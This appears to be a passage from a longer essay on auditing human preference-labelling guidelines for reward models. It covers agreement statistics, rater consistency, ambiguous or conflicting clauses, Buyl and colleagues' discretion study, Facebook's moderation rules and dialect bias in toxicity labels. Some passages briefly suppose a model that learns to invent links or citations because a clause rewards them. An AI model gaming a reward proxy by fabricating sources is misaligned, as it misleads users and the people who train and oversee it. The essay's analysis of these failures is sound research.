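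Most likely, definitions limit agreement between raters more than anything else when a guideline is short, and human error becomes the main limit as the guideline gets longer and better. To find where that shift happens for a word like "helpful", someone would have to take a few hundred disagreements and work out the cause of each, as Babarczy and colleagues did. This would be slow, but much cheaper than collecting the labels again.

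### What agreement between raters can show

Most projects report a single agreement figure instead. Raw percentages are hard to compare, because people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A_o is the observed rate of agreement between two raters and A_e is the rate expected by chance,

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e).

It uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) gives an example in which two people classify 100 utterances as statements or requests for information.

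| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 utterances, so A_o is 0.70. Rater A chooses "statement" 30% of the time and Rater B 40%. If they chose independently at those rates, they would both choose "statement" in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of cases and "request" in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so A_e is 0.54. Kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.70.

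Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of utterances are statements, two raters who guess at random, each choosing "statement" 95% of the time, will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. The same applies to labels for harm when nearly all responses are harmless.

Kappa is easier to calculate for preference pairs if the developer shuffles which response comes first. Each position then wins about half the time, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is roughly twice the observed agreement, minus one. OpenAI's 72.6% agreement between raters for InstructGPT corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers to about 0.26. Both are below 0.67, which computational linguists have often used as a threshold for acceptable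 data. Raters could be careless, the guideline vague, or the two responses almost equally good, and kappa alone isn't enough to tell which.

A high kappa can be just as misleading. Suppose a clause requires raters to prefer responses that include a link, but the model invents its links and the developer wants honest answers. Two conscientious raters label 100 pairs, each with one linked response, and both choose the linked response every time. Kappa is 1, but all 100 labels are wrong by the developer's standard. If one rater instead ignores the clause in 20 pairs and chooses the honest response, agreement falls to 80% and kappa to 0.6. A routine quality check would then flag that rater, even though their labels have improved.

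Artstein and Poesio point out that consistent results show only that raters share an understanding of the guideline. Two witnesses to an event can have the same prejudice and both be wrong. High agreement therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the guideline, though low agreement is a reason to look for one.

### Asking the same rater twice

An auditor can learn more by giving raters some of the same pairs again, once they have had time to forget their answers. Researchers in physiotherapy and speech pathology often report how well raters agree with themselves, but researchers who label text very rarely do. Raters' agreement with themselves and with each other can each be high or low, which gives four possibilities.

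| | Raters agree with each other | Raters disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Each rater gives the same answer again** | A clear clause, or a mistake that everyone shares | Different readings of a clause, or different values |
| **Raters change their answers** | A shared change between rounds, such as a revised guideline | Guessing, tiredness, or responses too similar to separate |

Disagreements between raters who each answer consistently are the most informative for an audit of the guideline, because carelessness is unlikely to explain them. Either the text allows more than one reading, or it leaves the decision to the rater's own values. To find out which, someone has to ask the raters what they took the relevant clause to mean.

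If raters disagree with each other and also change their own answers, the cause may be the pair of responses. A rater who sees two nearly identical responses has little choice but to guess. The guideline can still be at fault, since a clause may be so vague that nobody settles on one interpretation.

In the remaining combination, raters agree within each round but change their answers between rounds. Something must have moved them all in the same direction, because random slips would also make them disagree with each other. New instructions are an obvious possible cause.

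Repeated labels are worth paying for because they make it possible to separate real differences between raters from random noise. Suppose that on a certain pair, one rater chooses response A with probability p and another with probability q, each deciding afresh every time. The first rater repeats their own answer with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the second with probability q² + (1 − q)². The two agree with each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Averaging the raters' rates of agreement with themselves (their stability) and subtracting their rate of agreement with each other gives exactly (p − q)², which depends only on how far apart their probabilities are.

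A large group of raters can split six to four on a pair of responses in at least two ways. Every rater may be unsure and lean slightly towards the gentler response, choosing it 60% of the time. Or six in ten may always choose it and four in ten never choose it. With one label from each rater, the two cases look identical, and in both, two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time. A second round of labelling distinguishes them, because unsure raters repeat their own answers only 52% of the time, while decided raters always do. A clearer clause in the guideline might well bring the decided raters into agreement, but it would do little for the unsure ones if the two responses are about equally good.

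Raters who see a striking pair a second time may remember it and repeat their earlier answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Raters may also change an answer because they have changed their mind, which isn't a mistake when the question is about values.

### Inconsistent raters, steady misreadings and tiredness

A preference label looks the same whatever produced it. The rater may have had a real preference. They may have had no opinion and clicked on something anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. They may have formed a view on the spot from a passing cue, such as which response came first. Or they may have had a real preference but answered a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

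Consistency checks can catch the second and third of these fairly well. A developer can repeat a pair, swap the order of the responses, or reword the question, and then see whether the answer stays the same. These checks can change a dataset substantially, as they did the harm verdicts in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues.

The 18.6% of verdicts that flipped show how fragile majority labels can be, but they don't show that the dropped raters were at fault. Removing anyone from a small panel can flip a close vote. If five raters split three to two, removing two of them at random reverses the result three times in ten. A fair test would compare the flips from dropping inconsistent raters with those from dropping the same number at random.

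Filtering out inconsistent raters can hide a fault in the guideline. Raters may look inconsistent because a clause gave them no usable guidance, and removing them then discards the evidence of the fault without fixing the clause. An auditor should therefore check whether the inconsistent answers are spread across all kinds of prompts or concentrated on prompts where a few clauses apply. If they are concentrated, the main problem is probably those clauses rather than the raters.

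Consistency checks compare a rater's answers with their other answers rather than with what the developer meant, so a rater who consistently misreads the guideline can pass them all. Suppose the developer meant "helpful" as "likely to solve the user's problem", but a rater always reads it as "informative". Shown the same pair a month later, the rater will again choose the response with more information. Swapping the order of the responses won't change that choice, because the same response still contains more information. The rater's choices across several pairs won't contradict each other either, since responses can be ranked consistently by how much information they contain.

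Removing inconsistent raters may give more influence to a rater who consistently misreads the question, because that rater passes the filter while less certain colleagues who understood the question do not. The misreading is visible only on pairs where the intended and mistaken readings lead to different choices, such as a thorough survey of possible causes against a two-line answer that fixes the fault. If most raters share the misreading, their agreement will be high and won't reveal it.

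Fatigue could also explain many of these patterns. A tired rater may guess, which looks like ordinary noise, or fall back on a shortcut such as choosing the longer response, which looks like an interpretation of the guideline. The simplest way to distinguish fatigue from a fault in the guideline is to record when each label was made. If a rater's choices drift towards longer responses late in every session, whatever the topic, fatigue is the better explanation. A fault in the guideline is more likely if the preference appears from the first pair of a session, but only on prompts that a particular clause covers.

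The two causes can also combine. Without the electronic dictionary, Babarczy and colleagues' annotators needed more than five hours to tag 3,000 words, largely because they had to keep consulting the guideline. A preference rater with a few minutes for each pair will probably stop consulting the guideline as the day goes on, and will first misapply the clauses that are hardest to remember. Labels from late in the day would then make those clauses look ambiguous, even if a fresh rater with the guideline open could easily apply them.

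## Ambiguous and missing rules

Raters sometimes disagree because of the guideline, even when they are rested, careful and consulting it as they work. The text may use a term with several reasonable meanings, contain two clauses that favour different responses, or have no clause that covers the case. All three problems can produce the same split in the labels, such as six to four, but each needs a different fix.

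### Three ways to leave a label open

Suppose one guideline is to prefer the more concise response, and a user asks how to reset a router. One response is 30 words long, including ten words of pleasantries. The other has no padding but is 80 words long because it also explains how to save the settings first. Raters who think "concise" means short will choose the first, while those who think it means free of padding will choose the second. Defining the term with two or three examples would probably resolve the ambiguity.

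*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) reprints an example of conflicting considerations from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. A user wants to convince a friend to become an atheist. One response asks how the user would like to persuade the friend. The other calls this a big question and asks what the user knows about how belief in God can be good for the friend. The rater chose the second response. A clause in favour of obedience supports the first response, while a clause in favour of balance supports the second. Defining "obedient" more carefully wouldn't help, because raters can understand both clauses perfectly and still not know which should take priority.

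A guideline that covers only accuracy, harm and length has no rule about how stories should end. Suppose a user asks for a bedtime story about a fox, and the fox gets home in one response but not in the other. If the stories are equally long and harmless, raters will choose by taste. If seven in ten like happy endings, the reward model will learn to favour them, although nobody decided that it should. This is a value error if the developer wanted variety and forgot to include it in the guideline, but not if the developer has no view about endings.

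### Sentiment labels and whose feeling they describe

Researchers ran into these problems when they built sentiment corpora, which are collections of text labeled for the feeling in each passage. Their guidelines were often a single question that asked annotators whether a sentence or tweet was positive, negative or neutral. Mohammad's *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (2016) explains that this question has some advantages, since it relies on native speakers' intuitions and doesn't bias them with definitions. But it leaves annotators unsure how to label many kinds of sentence.

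Mohammad's *Challenges in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) treats the sentiment of the writer, the reader and other people or things as separate matters. One of its examples is "The war has created millions of refugees." The event is terrible, but the writer gives no clue to their own feelings, so the sentence is negative if the label describes the event and neutral if it describes the writer. A politician who tweets about a rival's misconduct may have a low opinion of the rival and be delighted by the news. "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" is good or bad news depending on which team the reader supports.

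Other projects asked annotators to identify the target of an opinion and then label the speaker's attitude towards it. These instructions were more precise, but they didn't cover the speaker's mood or descriptions of good and bad events, and could imply that such sentences were neutral. The refugee sentence could therefore have different labels in two corpora even if every annotator followed the instructions.

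Mohammad doesn't measure how often this happened. Research on abusive language suggests the damage can be extensive. The survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) reports a finding that researchers had used many different definitions for equivalent concepts, which made most public datasets incompatible.

Corpus builders often hid the problem by discarding disputed items. Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, reviewed how earlier projects handled disagreement over tweets. One project collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets and discarded the 794 (26.5%) without unanimous agreement. Most researchers who used another corpus, of tweets about a presidential debate, dropped 1,087 of its 3,238 tweets (33.6%) because fewer than two-thirds of annotators had agreed. A third project averaged the labels when there was no majority, so a tweet with two "strongly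 positive" labels, two "strongly negative" and one "neutral" would count as neutral.

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues built a new corpus of 7,026 tweets without discarding any. They collected about five labels per tweet from 181 crowdworkers, who each had to answer at least eight of ten test questions correctly before starting. The options were objective (no sentiment), positive, negative and complicated. They then trained a simple classifier and scored it with macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights every category equally and equals 1 for perfect predictions.

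| Annotators who chose the same label | Tweets | Share with the label "objective" | Classifier's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 2,415 (34.4%) | 78% | 0.80 |
| Four of five | 2,090 (29.7%) | 63% | 0.68 |
| Three of five | 1,968 (28.0%) | 50% | 0.53 |
| Two or fewer | 553 (7.9%) | | |

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues conclude from the falling scores that disagreement isn't simply human error. The scores alone can't establish that, since random mistakes would also make labels hard to predict. The column for objective tweets is better evidence. Careless mistakes should affect factual tweets about as often as emotional ones, but the disagreements were concentrated on tweets that expressed feeling.

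One tweet about missing the food the writer's family makes received two positive labels, two negative and one objective. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues describe the goal of sentiment analysis as finding the author's "attitude or emotional state", but this writer has a positive attitude toward the food and is sad to be without it.

The "complicated" option captured few ambiguous tweets. Only 13 tweets received that label from at least four annotators, and most of those clearly expressed mixed feelings, such as one from a writer who liked an iPhone despite finding it big and hard to use. Annotators usually gave ambiguous tweets an ordinary label and disagreed with each other. Good annotators protested when the researchers tried including "complicated" tweets among the test questions.

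Mohammad's guide offers two ways to repair the instructions. The first keeps one question but changes it to "What kind of language is the speaker using?" Annotators choose between positive, negative, sarcasm or mockery, a mixture of positive and negative, and neither. Their own opinion of the subject doesn't matter, so "Evolution makes no sense" is negative for every annotator. The example about France's victory is positive because of the "Yay!", and a German fan can give the same answer. The notes also tell annotators to choose the answer that most people would agree with, so the label is partly a prediction of other people's judgments.

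The second repair divides the task into four questions, so annotators no longer have to choose a single label. They identify the speaker's emotional state, the main target of opinion, the speaker's attitude to that target, and how most people regard the target. A sentence about a war that displaced millions can be negative on the last question while the speaker's emotional state remains unknown.

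Mohammad reports no agreement figures for either questionnaire, so it isn't clear how much they help. He warns that crowdworkers may struggle to tell some of the four questions apart, and that detailed instructions can backfire when annotators don't understand the subtleties or don't care to. Even so, the same kind of fix would suit many preference guidelines. For example, an instruction to pick the more harmful response leaves it unclear whether the harm is to the user, to someone the user mentions or to society.

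### When a definition helps

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) tested whether defining an ambiguous term improves agreement between annotators, using German tweets about the refugee crisis. The six researchers first labelled tweets themselves. Although they knew the published definitions of hate speech, their agreement was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

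In one study, 56 people each judged whether 20 tweets were hate speech, whether Twitter should ban them and how offensive they were. They were randomly split into a group of 25, who saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and a group of 31, who saw no definition. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, and the definition didn't consistently raise it.

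However, Twitter's definition did change the answers to one question. People who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for people who saw no definition. In the group that saw it, the answers about hate speech and banning differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues think these people had aligned their own opinions with the definition. Twitter had also written the definition as a prohibition, so people may have assumed that any tweet that met it should be banned. An auditor who looked only at agreement would have missed this effect, but a model trained on the pooled labels could learn it.

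Twenty tweets and 56 people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in agreement. But the result fits the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which a short definition also failed to raise agreement, while a detailed guideline raised it greatly. Twitter's rule depended on words such as "promote" and "attack", which are as open to interpretation as "hate speech" itself.

Comparing a short definition with a long guideline doesn't show whether length or content makes the difference. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) can separate the two because, for each type of bias, it gives each participant one of three concepts in either a short or a long version. The long version adds explanation and examples without changing the concept.

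The choice of definition can also affect which raters disagree. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) studied the task of finding arguments in text, using 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage and guidelines adapted from four earlier projects. Under the loosest guidelines, an opinionated statement that resembled a claim counted as an argument. The second set required a claim that supported or contested the topic, the third also required evidence or reasoning, and the strictest required evidence.

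The researchers recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups of similar size: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person labelled about ten sentences under one guideline, so that every sentence received one label from each group under each guideline.

Under the loosest guideline, the labels didn't differ significantly by politics, gender or age. Under each of the other three, they differed by both politics and gender, and conservative men accepted the most sentences. These results don't show that the loosest guideline was the fairest, because agreement between the groups was low under it too. Two groups can accept the same number of sentences but disagree about which ones to accept.

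Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues attribute these differences to the characteristics of the groups rather than to the complexity of the guidelines. The wording may still have contributed. The loosest guideline was the only one that didn't ask annotators to consider how a sentence related to the topic, so annotators' opinions about the minimum wage may have had less influence on their labels under that guideline.

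They also trained a classifier on about 17,000 sentences from the same corpus as their 600, and tested it on the new labels. It did slightly worse on conservative men's labels than on most others, but under any one guideline the groups' F1 scores differed by 0.04 at most. The choice of guideline made a bigger difference, with scores between 0.69 and 0.72 under the third guideline and between 0.58 and 0.60 under the strictest. The third guideline had an advantage because it was modelled on the one used to produce the training labels.

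Annotators of the Penn Treebank followed personal habit where the guideline left a gap about how to tag "ago". People in this experiment also filled gaps in a guideline themselves, and how they did so was partly associated with their politics and gender. If raters fill gaps in preference guidelines in a similar way, they will disagree systematically, and a reward model can learn that pattern.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

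Buyl and colleagues measured this freedom in preference data, in what they believe is the first empirical study of discretion in alignment. They take a list of principles and ask, for each one separately, which of two responses follows it better. The answer is 1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 for neither. Every preference pair then belongs to one of three classes:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
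- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

The conflict class corresponds to clashing clauses, and the indifference class corresponds to a missing clause. The method has no class for ambiguous terms because it assumes a judge who always knows what each principle means.

Raters have no legitimate discretion when the principles agree on which response is better. Buyl and colleagues define a rater's arbitrariness as the share of these consensus pairs in which the rater chose the other response, leaving out pairs on which the rater has no preference. If a rater has a preference on 200 consensus pairs and chooses against the principles on 50, arbitrariness is 25%.

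When principles conflict, the labels can show which ones a rater tends to follow. The supremacy of principle c over principle d is the share of their conflicts in which the rater sided with c. Buyl and colleagues give each principle a priority weight w so that sigmoid(w_c − w_d) matches the observed supremacies as closely as possible, and pairs that conflict more often count for more. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses.

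The discrepancy between two raters is roughly the share of pairs of principles that those raters rank in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings, about 50% for unrelated ones, and 100% for reversed ones.

The study used 21 one-sentence principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project, including "The AI should be obedient to the user." OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response in a pair followed each principle better, and could answer that neither did. Buyl and colleagues applied the method to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of human judgements about safety. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. For each principle, GPT-4o favoured neither response in more than half of the pairs.

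They compared the human labels with the choices made by reward models, language models fine-tuned with those reward models, and three models widely used at the time. The discrepancies below are measured against the human raters' general preferences.

| Source of the preferences | Arbitrariness, Anthropic | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, Anthropic | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
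| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

In Anthropic's dataset, human raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle took priority in all its conflicts with others. The raters gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect from people judging harmlessness.

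PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate human labels for helpfulness and safety. The priorities behind the general preferences differed from those behind the helpfulness labels by 25.6% and from those behind the safety labels by 32.1%. Asking people a narrower question changed the apparent priorities about as much as replacing the people with GPT-4o did.

The two reward models reproduced the human priorities fairly well. On Anthropic's pairs, they went against the consensus less often than people did, perhaps because training averages out isolated mistakes. They still went against it in more than a fifth of cases, which suggests that many of the human departures followed a pattern, although the reward models also made errors of their own.

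The fine-tuned language models had very different priorities, and Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to transfer human discretion to a policy. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker. They tested each model by asking it which of two responses was better, whereas RLHF had trained it to write responses. A model can learn to write what the reward model favours and remain bad at comparing answers. Llama-3's 50.3% on the PKU pairs is at chance level. RLHF also changed arbitrariness by at most about two percentage points, so the high figures mostly reflect the models' behaviour before RLHF.

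### What the human figures can't show

The crowdworkers had never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic had asked them to use their own intuitions, so anyone who ignored the principle about obedience broke no instruction. The 28.9% therefore measures how often the labels depart from a list that the researchers chose afterwards. It is not an error rate, and "arbitrary" is a harsh word for it. An auditor could get a more meaningful figure by checking the labels against the clauses that the crowdworkers were given.

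Another limitation, which Buyl and colleagues acknowledge, is that GPT-4o helped define the consensus it was then tested against, so its arbitrariness of under 1% is weak evidence about its judgement. Some of its verdicts are also doubtful. In one pair, a user says that some people will always be rich and others poor. GPT-4o labelled five principles, including human equality, as favouring a response about inequality of opportunity, and one, avoiding professional advice, as favouring a response in which the assistant asked whether the user thought social classes were inevitable. Neither response looks much like professional advice, but that one verdict made the pair count as conflict instead of consensus.

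AI judges may commonly give firm verdicts on ambiguous cases. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that language models tend to take a side when they judge questions on which people have no consensus. GPT-4o often chose "neither", so it wasn't forced to take a side, but some of its firm verdicts may conceal ambiguities in the principles.

A consensus can also rest on a single principle. If "avoid professional advice" favours one response and the other 20 principles favour neither, a rater's choice of the other response counts as arbitrary, even if that response was better written or more accurate.

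The priority weights have a related weakness, because a label doesn't record the rater's reason. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single preference may rest on several unrelated or conflicting reasons. The rater who chose the more balanced answer about atheism may have cared about balance, disliked atheism or preferred the longer response. The method would attribute the choice to balance in each case.

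### Could a better guideline remove the discretion?

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that no list of rules could remove ambiguity completely. He draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that a clear principle can still leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly the principle applies and how much it weighs against others. Adding rules doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to decide which rule takes precedence and what to do when none seems to apply. He recommends keeping a record of why one principle overrode another, much as judges give reasons for their decisions.

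As empirical support, Razeghi cites the conflicts and indifference that Buyl and colleagues found. Their figures show how much discretion 21 single sentences leave, but not how much would remain under a long guideline with definitions, priorities and worked cases. His argument establishes that some discretion will always remain, but the amount could be small.

Evidence from annotation suggests that better guidelines can remove much of the disagreement between annotators, as the detailed guideline did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models meant to predict individual annotators were more accurate for those who agreed more with others, and it suggests that dataset creators who want high model performance revise their guidelines to increase agreement. The finding is also a reason for caution, because the models were least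 accurate for people with unpopular opinions, and a guideline can raise agreement by overriding those opinions.

*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a project in which annotators looked for language that demeans autistic people. The initial definitions were too vague. The researchers discussed difficult sentences with the annotators over several rounds and rewrote the definitions in the fourth. But over half of the difficult sentences needed more context, which a definition can't supply. Showing annotators the surrounding conversation might have helped more than rewriting the definitions.

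Ambiguous terms are probably the easiest gap to repair, because a developer can ask raters how they interpret a term and then choose one meaning. Conflicts between principles are harder to repair. A strict ranking would settle them all, but human raters in Anthropic's dataset didn't follow one, and it would force raters to favour a trivial gain under a higher principle over a large gain under a lower one. Clauses for particular conflicts, such as between obedience and balance on religious questions, would fit the raters' judgements better. Twenty-one principles make 210 pairs, though some never conflict in practice, and stress tests of model specifications can help find those that do.

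Fixing one problem in a guideline can create another. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would reduce indifference but probably create more conflict, and that making principles more specific would reduce conflict but could increase indifference. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, so a developer has to check the whole guideline after adding a clause. Missing rules are the hardest to eliminate, because unusual cases keep appearing and a guideline that tried to cover them all would be too long to use.

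A developer with a one-line definition of "helpful" can probably remove most of the discretion it leaves raters by writing clauses for the common disputes, but should expect diminishing returns after that. Developers who want descriptive labels, which record raters' own views, have no reason to remove that discretion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, told raters to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric.

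Where guidelines leave raters discretion, a developer can at least ask how they used it. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) presents a preference dataset about how AI agents handle personal information. Its raters mark whether each response leaks sensitive information or misses something relevant, then choose a preference on a five-point scale or flag the pair as unsure. They must also explain their choice in writing, and an AI model checks whether the explanation supports the choice. The written reasons may be more useful than the "unsure" option, because Kenyon-Dean's annotators rarely agreed that a tweet was complicated. People sometimes invent reasons after the fact, but the reasons can still show a developer which word in the guidelines to define, for example if half the raters of the router pair write "shorter" and the other half write "no padding".

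## Clear rules that encode the wrong value

Asking raters for their reasons won't expose a clause that is clear but wrong, like the hypothetical one that rewarded links. Conscientious raters will apply it, agree with one another and cite it correctly when asked. To find the fault, someone has to compare the clause's results with its purpose.

A clause may set the wrong priority. If politeness outranks accuracy, raters have to choose a polite answer with the wrong dose of a medicine over a curt answer with the right one. A clause may also rely on a proxy, a feature that is easy to check and usually accompanies the quality the developer wants. Citations are a reasonable proxy for accuracy until a model starts inventing them, and the features that Balagopalan and colleagues asked about were a poor proxy for people's verdicts. Even when a clause is sound, raters may learn something unintended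 from its examples. If every good answer in a guideline ends with an offer of further help, raters may start to treat the offer as part of being helpful.

The best-documented cases come from content moderation, where reviewers decide which posts a social media company should delete. Journalists have obtained some of the rules, and the companies have had to defend them in public.

### Facebook's protected categories

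*Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) described documents that Facebook used to train its reviewers. On one slide, Facebook asked which of three groups it protected from hate speech (female drivers, Black children or white men) and gave white men as the correct answer.

A Facebook reviewer first checks whether the post contains an attack, such as a slur, a curse or a call for violence. If it does, the reviewer checks each trait that defines the target against a list of protected categories: race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. If every trait is on the list, Facebook deletes the post. If any trait is missing, the target is only a "subset" of a protected category, and Facebook gives the writer much more latitude.

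| Target | Traits on the list | Trait not on the list | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | None | Yes |
| Black children | Race | Age | No |
| Female drivers | Sex | Driving | No |
| "Radicalized" Muslims | Religion | Being radicalized | No |

Under this rule, Facebook would delete an attack on Black people in general, which includes Black children, but the same attack on Black children alone could stay up. A writer could remove any group's protection by adding a trait that isn't on the protected list, such as age, to the group's description.

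Facebook's actual decisions followed the same logic. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called in a post for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left it up. When Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist, Facebook deleted her post and disabled her account for seven days.

Two choices produced these results. One was Facebook's priority of defending all races and genders equally, whether or not a group had a history of persecution. Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected that this would "protect the people who least need it". Facebook replied that it wanted consistent standards worldwide. An auditor who works from the company's declared purpose can't call equal treatment an error, because Facebook intended it.

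The other choice, the subset test, is much harder to defend on Facebook's own terms. According to a person familiar with the decision, Facebook left subsets unprotected because groups such as female drivers didn't seem especially sensitive, and its default was to allow speech. That is a fair reason to permit jokes about drivers, but it doesn't apply to attacks on children. Facebook used the test as a proxy for whether an attack was serious, and the proxy worked for the example it had in mind, female drivers, but not for children.

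Facebook's rule for migrants used an even cruder proxy. After Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe, the company gave migrants "quasi-protected" status, which protected them from calls for violence and dehumanising generalisations but not from milder insults. Users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", because only the noun counted as dehumanising. Reviewers could easily apply this rule consistently, but few migrants would probably care about the difference.

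### What Facebook changed

After the report, Facebook added age to its protected characteristics, which dealt with the case of Black children, but it kept the subset test. ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules* pointed out later that year that the rules still allowed attacks on poor children, beautiful women and Indian taxi drivers.

*Hateful conduct*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta, goes further. It protects age when a post mentions it together with another protected characteristic, and it gives traits such as occupation some protection in the same circumstances. But its ban on the most severe attacks still doesn't cover attacks on groups that a post describes as violent or sexual criminals, or as less than half of a larger group.

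Some revisions reflect a change of purpose rather than a fault in the earlier rule. Meta loosened the policy in January 2025, and Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that users could now call ethnic groups "filth", a noun that the 2017 documents had ruled out even for migrants. Meta had decided to allow more hostile speech, so the revision doesn't show that the earlier ban had failed to do what Meta wanted at the time.

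Facebook also reconsidered its policy of equal treatment. In notes for an internal policy forum, Facebook (2019) discussed complaints that deleting comments such as "men are scum" ignored social dynamics. One option, which sounded reasonable, was to protect gender only against the most severe attacks. Its effect became clear only when staff looked at actual posts and found that men received more of the most severe attacks and women more of the milder ones. Under the change, Facebook would have deleted more attacks on men than on women, and left up many attacks on transgender people. Facebook kept the existing rule.

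By then, software was enforcing the policy as well. According to an internal document from April 2020 obtained by The Washington Post, roughly 90% of the hate speech Facebook took down consisted of statements of contempt, inferiority and disgust directed at white people and men, though the period this figure covers is unclear. Facebook's researchers had asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 hateful posts, and nearly all of the ten they rated worst were attacks on minorities.

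The researchers partly blamed the race-blind rules for the imbalance. They also found that the software concentrated on common, mild insults such as "men are pigs", and Facebook had barred it from automatically deleting many slurs because the software couldn't easily recognise friendly uses. The rules probably contributed, but nobody has measured by how much.

The researchers proposed limiting automatic deletion of hate speech to attacks on the five groups that users thought suffered the worst abuse, with an exception for direct threats. Executives rejected most of the plan, partly because the software would have stopped deleting attacks on women and Mexicans. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) describes a smaller change that they did accept. Facebook's software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous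 comments about white people, men and Americans, which reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day. The written policy still classed such comments as hate speech, so a model trained on the software's later deletions would have learned a different priority from the one in the policy.

### Offensive words and dialect

Researchers who build datasets of abusive language often show annotators a tweet without information about its author. Annotators then judge offensiveness by the wording, although the same words can be an insult from one speaker and ordinary conversation from another. "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday" in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxic language, gave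 the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

Sap and colleagues used vocabulary to estimate the dialect of tweets in two widely used datasets. In one dataset, of about 25,000 tweets, the probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on these labels wrongly classified 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Because they used the dataset's own labels to decide which tweets were inoffensive, these errors are in addition to any bias in the labels.

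The correlation alone doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong. The dataset's creators started from a list of terms associated with hate speech, which could have produced different mixtures of tweets in the two dialects. Sap and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

Their experiment is better evidence, because annotators judged the same 1,351 tweets under different instructions. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and a note that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Each tweet received five judgements from each group.

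Annotators in the control group said that 42.5% of tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% in the group shown each tweet's dialect. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in both the dialect group and a third group, whose instructions gave the author's likely race. Telling annotators the dialect did not significantly change whether they were offended themselves, but telling them the likely race lowered that average from 0.33 to 0.25.

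A few sentences of instruction therefore changed many labels, but this doesn't show that the new labels were right. The note strongly implied that some words were harmless, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that people may have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and speakers of the dialect would be better judges of what it means.

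Pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend someone. An auditor would have to compare the labels by dialect to find out whether the annotators treated the two dialects alike.

### Examples that teach too much

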